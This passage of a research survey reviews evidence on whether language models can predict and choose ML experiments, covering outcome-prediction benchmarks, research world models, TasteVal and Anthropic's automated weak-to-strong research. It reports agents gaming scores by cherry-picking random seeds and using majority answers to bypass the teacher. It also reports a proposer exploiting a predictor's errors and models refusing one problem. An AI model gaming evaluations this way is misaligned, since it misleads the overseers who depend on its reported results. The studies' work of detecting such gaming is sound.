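All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Some underestimation is appropriate, because forecasters who are unsure should avoid extreme predictions. In a plot of predictions against outcomes, the fitted line for an ideally cautious forecaster has a slope equal to R². Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. When it predicted an unusually large change, the actual change was on average only about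 0.8 times (0.49/0.61) as far from the average as predicted.

Accuracy also varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 for the competition on recognising abusive comments but 0.39 for the one on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on a leaf-classification task. Some of the best results may come from memory, because people have discussed these competitions online for years and the models' training data may include accounts of what worked.

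Even a perfect judge could not score 100% on such tests, because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they don't know how much of the remaining error was noise. The limit can be quite low. When Zheng and colleagues compared programs, the one that scored higher in trial runs was better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. Their best model picked the better program 61.5% of the time without running anything, which is about half as far above chance as the trial runs. *TasteVal* found something similar when models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. They have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will stay the same and the limit set by noise.

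### Whether more reasoning helps

Unlike *ArchitectureIQ*, Bansal and colleagues found that reasoning helped the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two models. The improvement was clearly more than noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

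The two results conflict less than they appear to. If gains follow a normal curve, a predictor whose correlation with the outcome is r picks the better of two ideas with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Opus 5.5's correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.70, which would raise this probability from 70% to 75%. With only 50 questions, *ArchitectureIQ* could not reliably detect differences of less than about seven percentage points, so it could easily have missed a five-point improvement.

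The tasks also differ in how much there is to work out. A competition program may be long, and careful reading might reveal that a change will exceed the time limit or that a new column contains the answer. The *ArchitectureIQ* questions are shorter, and there may be little left to find after comparing the learning rates. This could explain why the models so rarely changed their answers on *ArchitectureIQ*, which the small number of questions cannot explain.

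Other studies suggest that reasoning helps modestly. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a model was right 61.3% of the time when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered immediately. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes to the training of a small language model. Going from low to maximum reasoning raised the rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while showing the model results from earlier experiments helped far more. Models seem to be limited more by their knowledge of training than by how long they reason.

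### Familiar and unfamiliar ground

Predictions are most reliable for common changes in familiar situations. Adjusting an optimizer is the clearest example, because the effects are regular and both researchers and language models have seen many examples. The best models can also match settings to their effects in real training runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed nine models two training curves and two sets of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. Five models were right more than 80% of the time, and three did no better than chance.

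The researchers also gave models the first fifth of a run and asked them to predict the rest. The forecasts were good for smooth loss curves but much worse for sparsely recorded runs. Neither language models nor ordinary curve-fitting programs could reliably predict which runs would fail. The study did not include human forecasters, but its results are a reason to be cautious when researchers say they can tell from an early curve that a run will fail.

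People also have trouble with unfamiliar data. Liu describes a friend in computer vision who said that a trick had improved results in every case he had seen. Liu suspected that it would make language models worse, and when the friend tried it, it did. Kahneman and Klein's warning about fractionated expertise applies here. The friend's experience was sound but covered only one field, so he could not have learned from it where the trick stops working.

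Intuition is even weaker for changes in architecture, and the available tests may understate this weakness. The networks in *ArchitectureIQ* all combine standard parts in different arrangements, and even the best models got about four in ten of the questions about them wrong. None of these studies specifically tested predictions about components that nobody had used before, such as batch normalization in 2015.

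## Learning to predict results from records of past experiments

Researchers develop a feel for training by watching experiments succeed and fail over many years. A language model can read hundreds of experimental records at once, so it might develop the same judgment much sooner, if the records exist and contain what it needs to learn.

### How a model learns from old results

Studies of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

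1. Researchers collect experiments with known results. Each item may be a single run, with its settings and score, or a pair of ideas that someone has tried on the same task.
2. They remove the results from the descriptions and set some of the items aside for testing.
3. They teach the model with the remaining items and their results. They can fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights with further training, or put the records in its prompt and leave the weights alone.
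4. They ask the model to predict the results of the items they set aside, and count how often it is right.

Fine-tuning on pairs uses the loss

−ln P(winner | goal, idea A, idea B)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the idea that actually won. The loss is 0.69 if the model is undecided, 0.11 if it is 90% sure of the right idea, and 2.30 if it is 90% sure of the wrong one. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs. Nobody has to tell the model why an idea won.

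The test is fair only if the answers were not in the model's training data. Researchers therefore try to test the model on work that appeared after that data ends, or on unpublished work.

### Which of two published ideas won

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, built from papers at ten AI conferences. A language model extracted the research goal, the competing ideas and the results from each paper, then wrote a description of each idea without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the descriptions of rival methods came from the papers that introduced them.

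They paired ideas only within the same paper, because settings or data may differ between papers. Each pair needed at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The model they fine-tuned was GPT-4.1, whose training data ends on 1 June 2024, and every test pair had at least one idea published after that date.

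Their system also searches for earlier papers before it decides. Because at least one idea is new, it looks for work on similar ideas or on parts of the new one, rather than for the answer itself. It then summarises each paper as it relates to the question and discards the irrelevant ones. Details beyond the abstract mattered. On 600 of the test pairs, ordinary GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time without any papers, 39% with abstracts and 53% with summaries of whole papers.

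On the full test, the fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for ordinary GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on the model's own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and it scored 48%. Training on results alone worked much better, perhaps because much of the reasoning was wrong even when the answer was right.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

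To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 difficult pairs on five topics. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote counted as the experts' answer. The experts were right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%. The experts' accuracy rose to 60% when the best expert on each topic was chosen with hindsight.

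That means the experts were right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The test was so small that the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere between about 35% and 63%. Still, they did much worse than the researchers in *ArchitectureIQ*, who clearly did better than guessing. The *ArchitectureIQ* questions came with complete code and always had a clear winner, while Wen's experts saw only summaries of ideas, and both ideas in a pair had usually been good enough for someone to publish. The experts' result suggests that researchers' intuition is weak when they judge other people's methods from a description. It is weaker evidence of how well they choose experiments in a project whose code and past failures they know.

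The system may also have learned something other than judgment, such as how winning ideas are usually described. Wen and colleagues checked for this by splitting the test pairs by features that might reveal the winner. Accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and it did not collapse when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. The system did favour specialised ideas, scoring 81% when the more specialised idea had won and 62% when it had lost.

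The most demanding test used 35 ideas that had never been on the internet. They were new ways of prompting language models, some proposed by researchers and some by a language model. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs of a new idea and its baseline, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. It would also be useful to compare the system with a rule that always picks the baseline, since many new ideas fail.

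### What untuned models can do now

Wen and colleagues reported that the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing without fine-tuning. This was partly due to strict scoring. They asked the models each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a pair as right only if both answers were right. Under this rule, a model that answers at random scores 25%, one that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one with consistent but baseless preferences scores 50%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, its 52% would mean it was right on 65% of the others. The experts answered each question only once, so the system was scored more strictly than they were.

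Bansal and colleagues and *ArchitectureIQ* both found that newer models clearly do better than chance without special training. *TasteVal* extrapolates from the progress of successive models and predicts that by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031), models will close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by noise.

Untuned models can already save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step. An untuned open-weight model read earlier programs and their scores, then chose which candidate to run. With this help, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the results that otherwise took 24.

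These tests differ from Wen's, so we can't infer from them how a current model would do on the same pairs. Repeating Wen's test would not settle this either, because current models were probably trained on the papers that the pairs came from.

### Small models and single benchmarks

A majority vote over several benchmarks hides cases where an idea wins on one benchmark and loses on another. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) therefore asked which of two ideas scored higher on a single benchmark. They made 11,488 pairs from the results on public leaderboards for language tasks, 869 of them for testing. They used the same strict scoring as Wen and colleagues.

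An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 20% before fine-tuning and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. A laboratory therefore doesn't need a leading model to get good predictions on familiar benchmarks.

The small model's advantage disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues also tried their models on Wen's pairs, where the best version scored 67.5%. They compare this with untuned GPT-4.1, which scored 51.4%, but Wen's own fine-tuned system had scored 77%. Each system did best on pairs made in the same way as its training pairs, so some of what each learned must be specific to the source of those pairs.

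The leaderboards also make the task easier in ways that don't reflect judgment. No idea appeared in both the training and test pairs, but both sets covered the same years. The model could therefore have learned which families of methods scored best at the time, and a researcher choosing the next experiment cannot know that. Leaderboard entries come from different papers, so a higher score may reflect more careful tuning rather than a better idea. Wen and colleagues avoided cross-paper pairs for this reason.

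Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices, so they rewarded it for correct answers preceded by reasoning. One version stopped giving reasons but still predicted well. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Like the subjects of the electric-shock experiment that Polanyi cites, these models could predict results but could not explain how they did it.

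### Research World Models

A researcher's own recent experiments are usually more relevant than published papers. Wang and colleagues tested how much records of such experiments help a language model predict experimental results. They call a model used this way a research world model. They collected 2,653 records, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours to produce, from nine settings. Six settings involved training small language models from scratch. The other three involved improving a model's mathematics, improving its programming, and making a finished model run faster. Each record describes the setting, the change someone made and the resulting gain or loss.

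They put the records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, without any fine-tuning, and asked it to predict the gain from changes it had not seen. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains when the records came from the same setting. Nearest neighbours is a simple formula that predicts the median gain of the most similar past experiments.

| Setting | Records shown | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records | Nearest neighbours |
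|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Programming training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Running speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On average, the records raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. If gains follow a normal curve, that means picking the better of two changes about 79% of the time instead of 68%.

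Records from other settings helped less. For each of five of the language-model settings, Wang and colleagues gave Opus 244 records from the other four, leaving out any change that closely resembled one in the test. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, or from about 72% to 77% of pairs ordered correctly, though in two of the five settings the improvement could be noise. The five models were also quite similar. All had roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, and two were different sizes of the same design. The experiment shows that experience carries over between similar problems, but it does not test whether experience with language models would help with, say, robots.

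Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus had to pick three of 16 changes, records from the same setting reduced the gap between its best pick and the best available change by 58% on average, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer search on the small OLMo3 model. In each of eight rounds, Opus was given sixteen new candidates and chose three to run, and it received the results before the next round. The best gain it found was 15.8% larger on average when it started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when the 244 records came from other settings.

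The 244 earlier experiments don't count towards the 24, although there are about ten times as many of them. A laboratory that had to run them just for this search could instead have run all 128 candidates and been certain of finding the best. Records save computing only if they already exist or if many later searches can use them. The 11.6% is therefore more interesting than the 15.8%, because it came from experience a laboratory might already have when it starts on a new model.

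Records also helped far more than extra reasoning. On the same OLMo3 model, adding them at the lowest reasoning setting raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.89, while maximum reasoning without records hardly raised it. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models, and the weakest one with records (0.64) beat the strongest one without them (0.62). In this setting, then, the models mainly lacked facts about how this particular network responds to changes.

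### When experience misleads

Past results can lead to wrong predictions if the new setting differs in an important way. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer, on a small language model called Nanochat. Most similar changes had helped in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbour formula predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus, which had seen no records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

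In this case, the records led to a wrong prediction from the formula but not from the language model. Opus had Nanochat's recipe and enough knowledge of optimizers to recognize that the change would be different there. Across all the Nanochat experiments, records from elsewhere raised Opus's correlation from 0.57 to 0.71, while the formula's was slightly negative. Using experience well seems to require some understanding of when it applies, as it did for Liu's friend in computer vision, whose reliable trick failed on language models.

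Language models can also make systematic mistakes, which become dangerous when another program learns to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to small language models. They estimated that scoring every proposal with a real run could take more than a million GPU-hours, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict each result from 100 records and rewarded the proposer for proposals with high predicted gains.

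At first, GPT-6 Sol ranked two proposals correctly 72% of the time. During training, the proposer shifted towards ideas that GPT-6 Sol overrated, and GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the new proposals fell to 37%, worse than chance. For example, it predicted that a certain optimizer change would help Nanochat, but the change was harmful. The share of Nanochat proposals that used this change rose from 30% to 79%.

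Lin and colleagues fixed this by pausing three times to run some of the highest-rated proposals as real experiments and add the results to the records. After the first pause, the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy stayed above 60%. The trained proposer's ideas improved conventional language models by 0.017 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.006 for ideas from GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt.

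Running randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones gave a smaller gain of 0.011. Testing the highest-rated proposals corrects the predictor where its mistakes do the most harm, but it can't reveal good proposals that the predictor rated too low.

### Failures, private logs and word of mouth

The published record makes ideas look better than they are, because researchers rarely write up experiments that failed. Suppose a trick works in three attempts out of ten, and researchers publish all three successes but only one of the seven failures. Anyone who learns from the papers will see it work three times out of four. Comparing ideas in pairs reduces the problem, since the loser appears next to the winner. But the losers in published comparisons are mostly established methods that worked well elsewhere, and ideas that never worked are largely missing.

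Public training logs fill part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues searched nearly 48,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and could read training records for 4,503 of them. People are more likely to upload a finished model than an abandoned one, so failures are probably rare there too. Many of the logs are also too sparse to learn much from. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the score for repeating the last recorded value, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 on training runs from large, well-documented projects and 0.31 on runs by community members. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the drop to sparse and noisy logging.

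They note that no method could reliably predict failed runs, which are also among the results people write up least often. More records of failures might therefore help. But the loss curve may give little warning of failure, and a forecaster would then need other data, such as the gradients or the model's outputs.

The richest records are the internal logs of large AI companies, which outsiders can't see. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Wang and colleagues use, reproducing their 2,653 records would cost about half a million dollars, and most of those records came from very small models. They warn that better prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives. Published tests may also underestimate what large AI companies can do, because their models could learn from far more experiments, on much larger networks.

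Automated researchers can produce their own records of failure. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and run programs for 17 data-science competitions, then fine-tuned a small model on 497,056 of these programs to predict their scores. They kept the failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. On new programs for the same competitions, the fine-tuned model's predicted score was within 5% of the real one 78% of the time. Copying the score of the most similar old program achieved 56%, so much of the model's accuracy came from learning which scores are typical. Ko and colleagues could collect so many runs because these programs take little compute to run, whereas nobody can collect half a million failed training runs of large language models.

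Even a complete log leaves out why someone ran an experiment, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. Researchers pass on much of this in conversation, as the builders of the TEA laser did. Collins doubts that a machine could acquire all of it without belonging to the research community. A company could record more of it by asking researchers to write down what they expect before each run, or by interviewing them about particular decisions.

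### Attempts to write the advice down

Some practitioners have tried to write down what they know. In 2012, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning*, a list of twelve lessons that he called "folk knowledge" because they were hard to find in textbooks. One lesson was that more data often beats a cleverer algorithm, which later experience with language models has supported. Another was that success depends mainly on feature engineering, which means choosing by hand which properties of the data a program should use. In the same year, AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by learning such properties from the data, and deep-learning researchers soon did much less feature engineering. Readers could not have told from the list alone where that lesson would stop applying.

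Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) is more detailed, and much of it covers how to learn from experiments. It recommends that researchers sort hyperparameters into three groups before each round of runs. Scientific hyperparameters are those they want to learn about, nuisance hyperparameters must be tuned for the comparison to be fair, and fixed hyperparameters stay the same. For example, someone who wants to know whether more layers help should find the best learning rate separately for each number of layers. Otherwise the deeper network may do worse only because the learning rate suited the shallower one.

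A beginner can follow this procedure without any feel for training and will gain reliable experience by doing so. But the procedure doesn't specify which of a hundred possible changes to try first. The twenty rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote for *ArchitectureIQ*, which improved GPT-4o's predictions, come closer to providing that guidance. Researchers could measure how much of the experts' judgment the playbook contains by comparing a model's predictions before and after giving it the playbook.

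### Three routes to better judgment

An automated researcher could in principle improve its judgment by observing more experiments, learning more from each one, or thinking longer about what it already knows.

There is good evidence that more observations improve predictions, provided that they are relevant. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the three past runs most similar to the one it had to forecast. When they picked these from a database of 17 runs, the model's error fell by about 10%, which could be noise. With 1,726 runs it fell by 39%, because the larger database usually contained a closer match. But when they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on public runs, its forecasts of reinforcement learning rewards got worse as the training set grew from 918 runs to 8,727.

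How much a learner gains from each experiment depends partly on what it already knows. In the tests with records from other settings, Wang and colleagues gave the same 244 records to Opus and to two statistical formulas. Opus reached a correlation of 0.73, while the formulas reached 0.36 and 0.25. Opus would have reached 0.63 without any records, so most of its lead came from earlier knowledge, which also helped it interpret the new results. In the programming setting, 34 records raised its correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

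Lin and colleagues found that putting 300 records in a model's prompt improved its proposals on average, while fine-tuning it on the same 300 did not reliably help. These studies gave the records only to models, so it is still unclear whether models learn faster than people. A fair comparison would have experienced researchers study the same 320 OLMo3 experiments as Opus and then predict the results of the same new experiments.

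Longer deliberation has produced the smallest gains so far. The evidence comes from Wang's comparison of reasoning levels and from a test in which Zhao and colleagues let two models work on each forecast for up to twenty steps, reading files, running code and, in one version, searching the literature. This cost between 2 and 18 times as much as a single answer. It improved Claude Opus 5's forecasts in one of three kinds of training but did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's. Giving the models the curves of related runs, without these tools, reduced their errors by 24% and 44%.

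*You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that this limit applies even to an imaginary researcher who is inhumanly fast, reasons better than anyone else and knows everything already known. Such a researcher would still have to run experiments to learn details that nobody has discovered yet. Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments needed by identifying which ones would be most informative.

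## Automated researchers that choose their own experiments

An automated researcher has to choose a series of experiments, and each choice depends on the results so far. It also has to decide whether a small improvement is real, when to cancel a run and when to give up on an approach. A model that predicts the results of individual experiments well could still manage a project badly, for instance by refining a mediocre idea until its computing time runs out.

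### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research created *TasteVal*, in which a separate agent does the programming, to measure how well a researcher handles such a series. They published the results in October 2026 but kept the eight research problems secret so that future models can't learn the answers.

They did publish one problem that they left out of the test. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average loss, with every language weighted equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the few Zulu pages and how to recognise spam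 and cookie notices in nine languages.

A run goes as follows.

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A monitoring model sends the description back if it contains code or leaves research decisions open.
2. A second model, the Coder, writes the code and runs the experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote the description. If an important detail is missing, it reports a failure instead of filling the gap.
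3. The Coder reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to do next.
4. The Researcher reads the report, which includes a score on one set of data, and designs the next experiment. A score on separate data, which the Researcher never sees, decides the final result.

The run ends when the Researcher has used its 40 hours of processor time, or after 120 hours in total. The processor's clock stops while the Researcher thinks, so thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

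Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same Coder and the same budgets as the models, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

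### How to calculate the compute multiplier

Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score, and a model reaches the same score after 20 hours. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. In general,

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s / model's hours to reach score s

where s is the final score of whichever run did worse. The worse run counts as having used its whole budget. If a model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

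Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across runs and problems with a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one problem and half as fast on another gets a multiplier of 1. Models that never reach even the expert's first score would all get the same multiplier, however bad they were, so Jaffe and Sherburn first compare very weak models with GPT-4 and then convert the result.

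A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same processor. It does not mean that half as many processors would be enough, because a longer run gives the researcher more rounds of learning from results, while extra processors only allow more experiments in each round.

### Faster than the best expert

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per problem. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 0.07. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 1.7. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the problems, which hardly changes their results.

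This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because their multipliers average all their runs, whereas the baseline is the best result from two or more experts on each problem. Opus 5.5's runs were also cheaper, at an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

The experts may have had a different handicap, because they could not look at the code. During a run, a Researcher can ask another model what the Coder is doing. All 24 experts did so, typically 28 times, while the models that asked questions typically asked four. The experts may have missed information they usually get from their own programs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether splitting the work held back a model. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as with a separate Coder. They did not run the same check on people.

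### Why the two trends differ

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated in this way. They doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, measured as a fraction of the expert's improvement over a deliberately weak solution.

The two measures can grow at different rates because late in a project, a small gain in quality takes a lot of time. Suppose an expert's score after h hours is

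ln(1 + h) / ln(41)

This rises quickly at first, then slowly, and reaches 1 at 40 hours. Suppose also that a model follows the same curve but moves along it m times as fast. Its compute multiplier is then m, and if its final score is p, then

m = (41ᵖ − 1) / 40

The table shows what happens to the multiplier as the final score doubles.

| Model's final score (expert = 1) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
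| 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 |

The first doubling of the score raises the compute multiplier about 3.5-fold, the second 7-fold and the third 42-fold. The multiplier would therefore accelerate even if models' final scores kept growing at the same steady rate.

Real projects may not follow this curve, but it fits the reported trends quite well. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about 85-fold, which on this curve corresponds to a sixfold rise in the final score. A score that doubles every 14.6 months rises sixfold in a little over three years, roughly the time between the two models' releases. December 2025 may therefore not mark a change in how fast models improve. But the final scores also showed a slight bend at that date, which might have been significant in a test with more problems.

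The multiplier is still the more useful measure for a laboratory short of processors, because it shows how much computing time a better researcher would save. But a forecast that extends the 3.0-month trend assumes that the acceleration will last, and the final scores do not independently support that assumption.

### How the models and the experts worked

Older models such as o1 usually found one solution that worked and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. Newer models make better use of a long run. Results improved after the thirtieth hour in 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

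The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily have kept changes that had only appeared to help by chance. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable combined several training runs in one experiment and rarely cancelled one unless there was a bug.

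More thinking between experiments may help. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to produce 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in ordinary runs, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the difference could be chance. The model began to write down numerical predictions before experiments and to list the results that would make it stop an experiment early. Nanda advises human researchers to do something similar with predictions.

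When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, it trained about three times as many networks as it did through the Coder, but its results were no better. This is weak evidence that the number of trials was not what limited its results, because it may have trained smaller networks or trained them for less time.

### Whether to call this taste

Research taste usually includes choosing the problem, but *TasteVal* supplies every problem. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and say they measure only the "experimental" part. They also chose problems that are easy to check. The work needs only one processor, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Kahneman and Klein expect good intuition to develop under such conditions, so the results may not apply to projects where feedback is slow or unclear.

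Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much clear feedback matters by withholding the scoring method on four problems and telling the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few problems neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score, so these figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data as a test, but the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

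In stronger runs, the models usually did more than tune existing recipes. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones contain a component not found in the literature. Most submissions from weak runs were tuned, while most from runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more were composed. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

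This only partly supports the sceptic, because the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. If combining known components well does not count as taste, then *TasteVal* did not detect taste in the experts, and the problems may not reward invention within 40 hours. The models have caught up with experts at a kind of research that experts also do by choosing and combining known components. Everyone had the same Coder, processor and hours, so the models caught up mainly by choosing and interpreting experiments better than earlier models had.

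### 129 wrong turns

*TasteVal* uses artificial projects, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test based on real ones. Between January and March 2026, the company's researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track.

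Various Claude models then read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. An equally good researcher who makes different mistakes would win more than half the time at such moments. By that standard, 51% suggests that Opus 4.5 was probably worse than the researchers at ordinary moments. Mythos Preview's 64% might mean that it is better, equal or still somewhat worse, and finding out which would require also testing moments when the researcher chose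 well.

The judging may also have favoured the models. The judge knew what had gone wrong with the researcher's step, but any flaws in the model's step were still hidden because nobody had tried it. A Claude judge might also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. The rise is a little larger than chance would normally produce with 129 cases.

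Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust, and recognising that an approach is a dead end. The test covers the last of these. In *TasteVal*, the experts habitually repeated runs, which suggests that Anthropic is right about trusting results.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Two projects at Anthropic gave teams of agents an open research problem and let them choose every experiment. The first, from April 2026, concerned a problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

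PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the small model, the student is the larger model trained with the teacher's help, and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 65% and the ceiling's is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing and testing their own methods and sharing results and code in a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

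The people's task was to tune known methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents also had far more working hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues found that unlimited submissions made cheating worse. Some agents tried one random seed after another and kept the one that happened to score best. On a mathematics version of the task, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could do well without using the teacher. This is why the researchers used the mathematics and programming tasks only for later checks.

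The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another leading method worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could be noise. They think they may have extracted the larger model's opinions too crudely. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them. A human researcher can make the same mistake, but an agent that runs hundreds of hours of trials against one score has many more chances to make it.

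Some of the methods that worked were of a kind the researchers had expected to fail. In one, the agent kept only the training examples whose labels agreed with how the larger model already grouped similar texts, and reached a PGR of 0.75. If the researchers had chosen the experiments themselves, they would have wrongly ruled these methods out.

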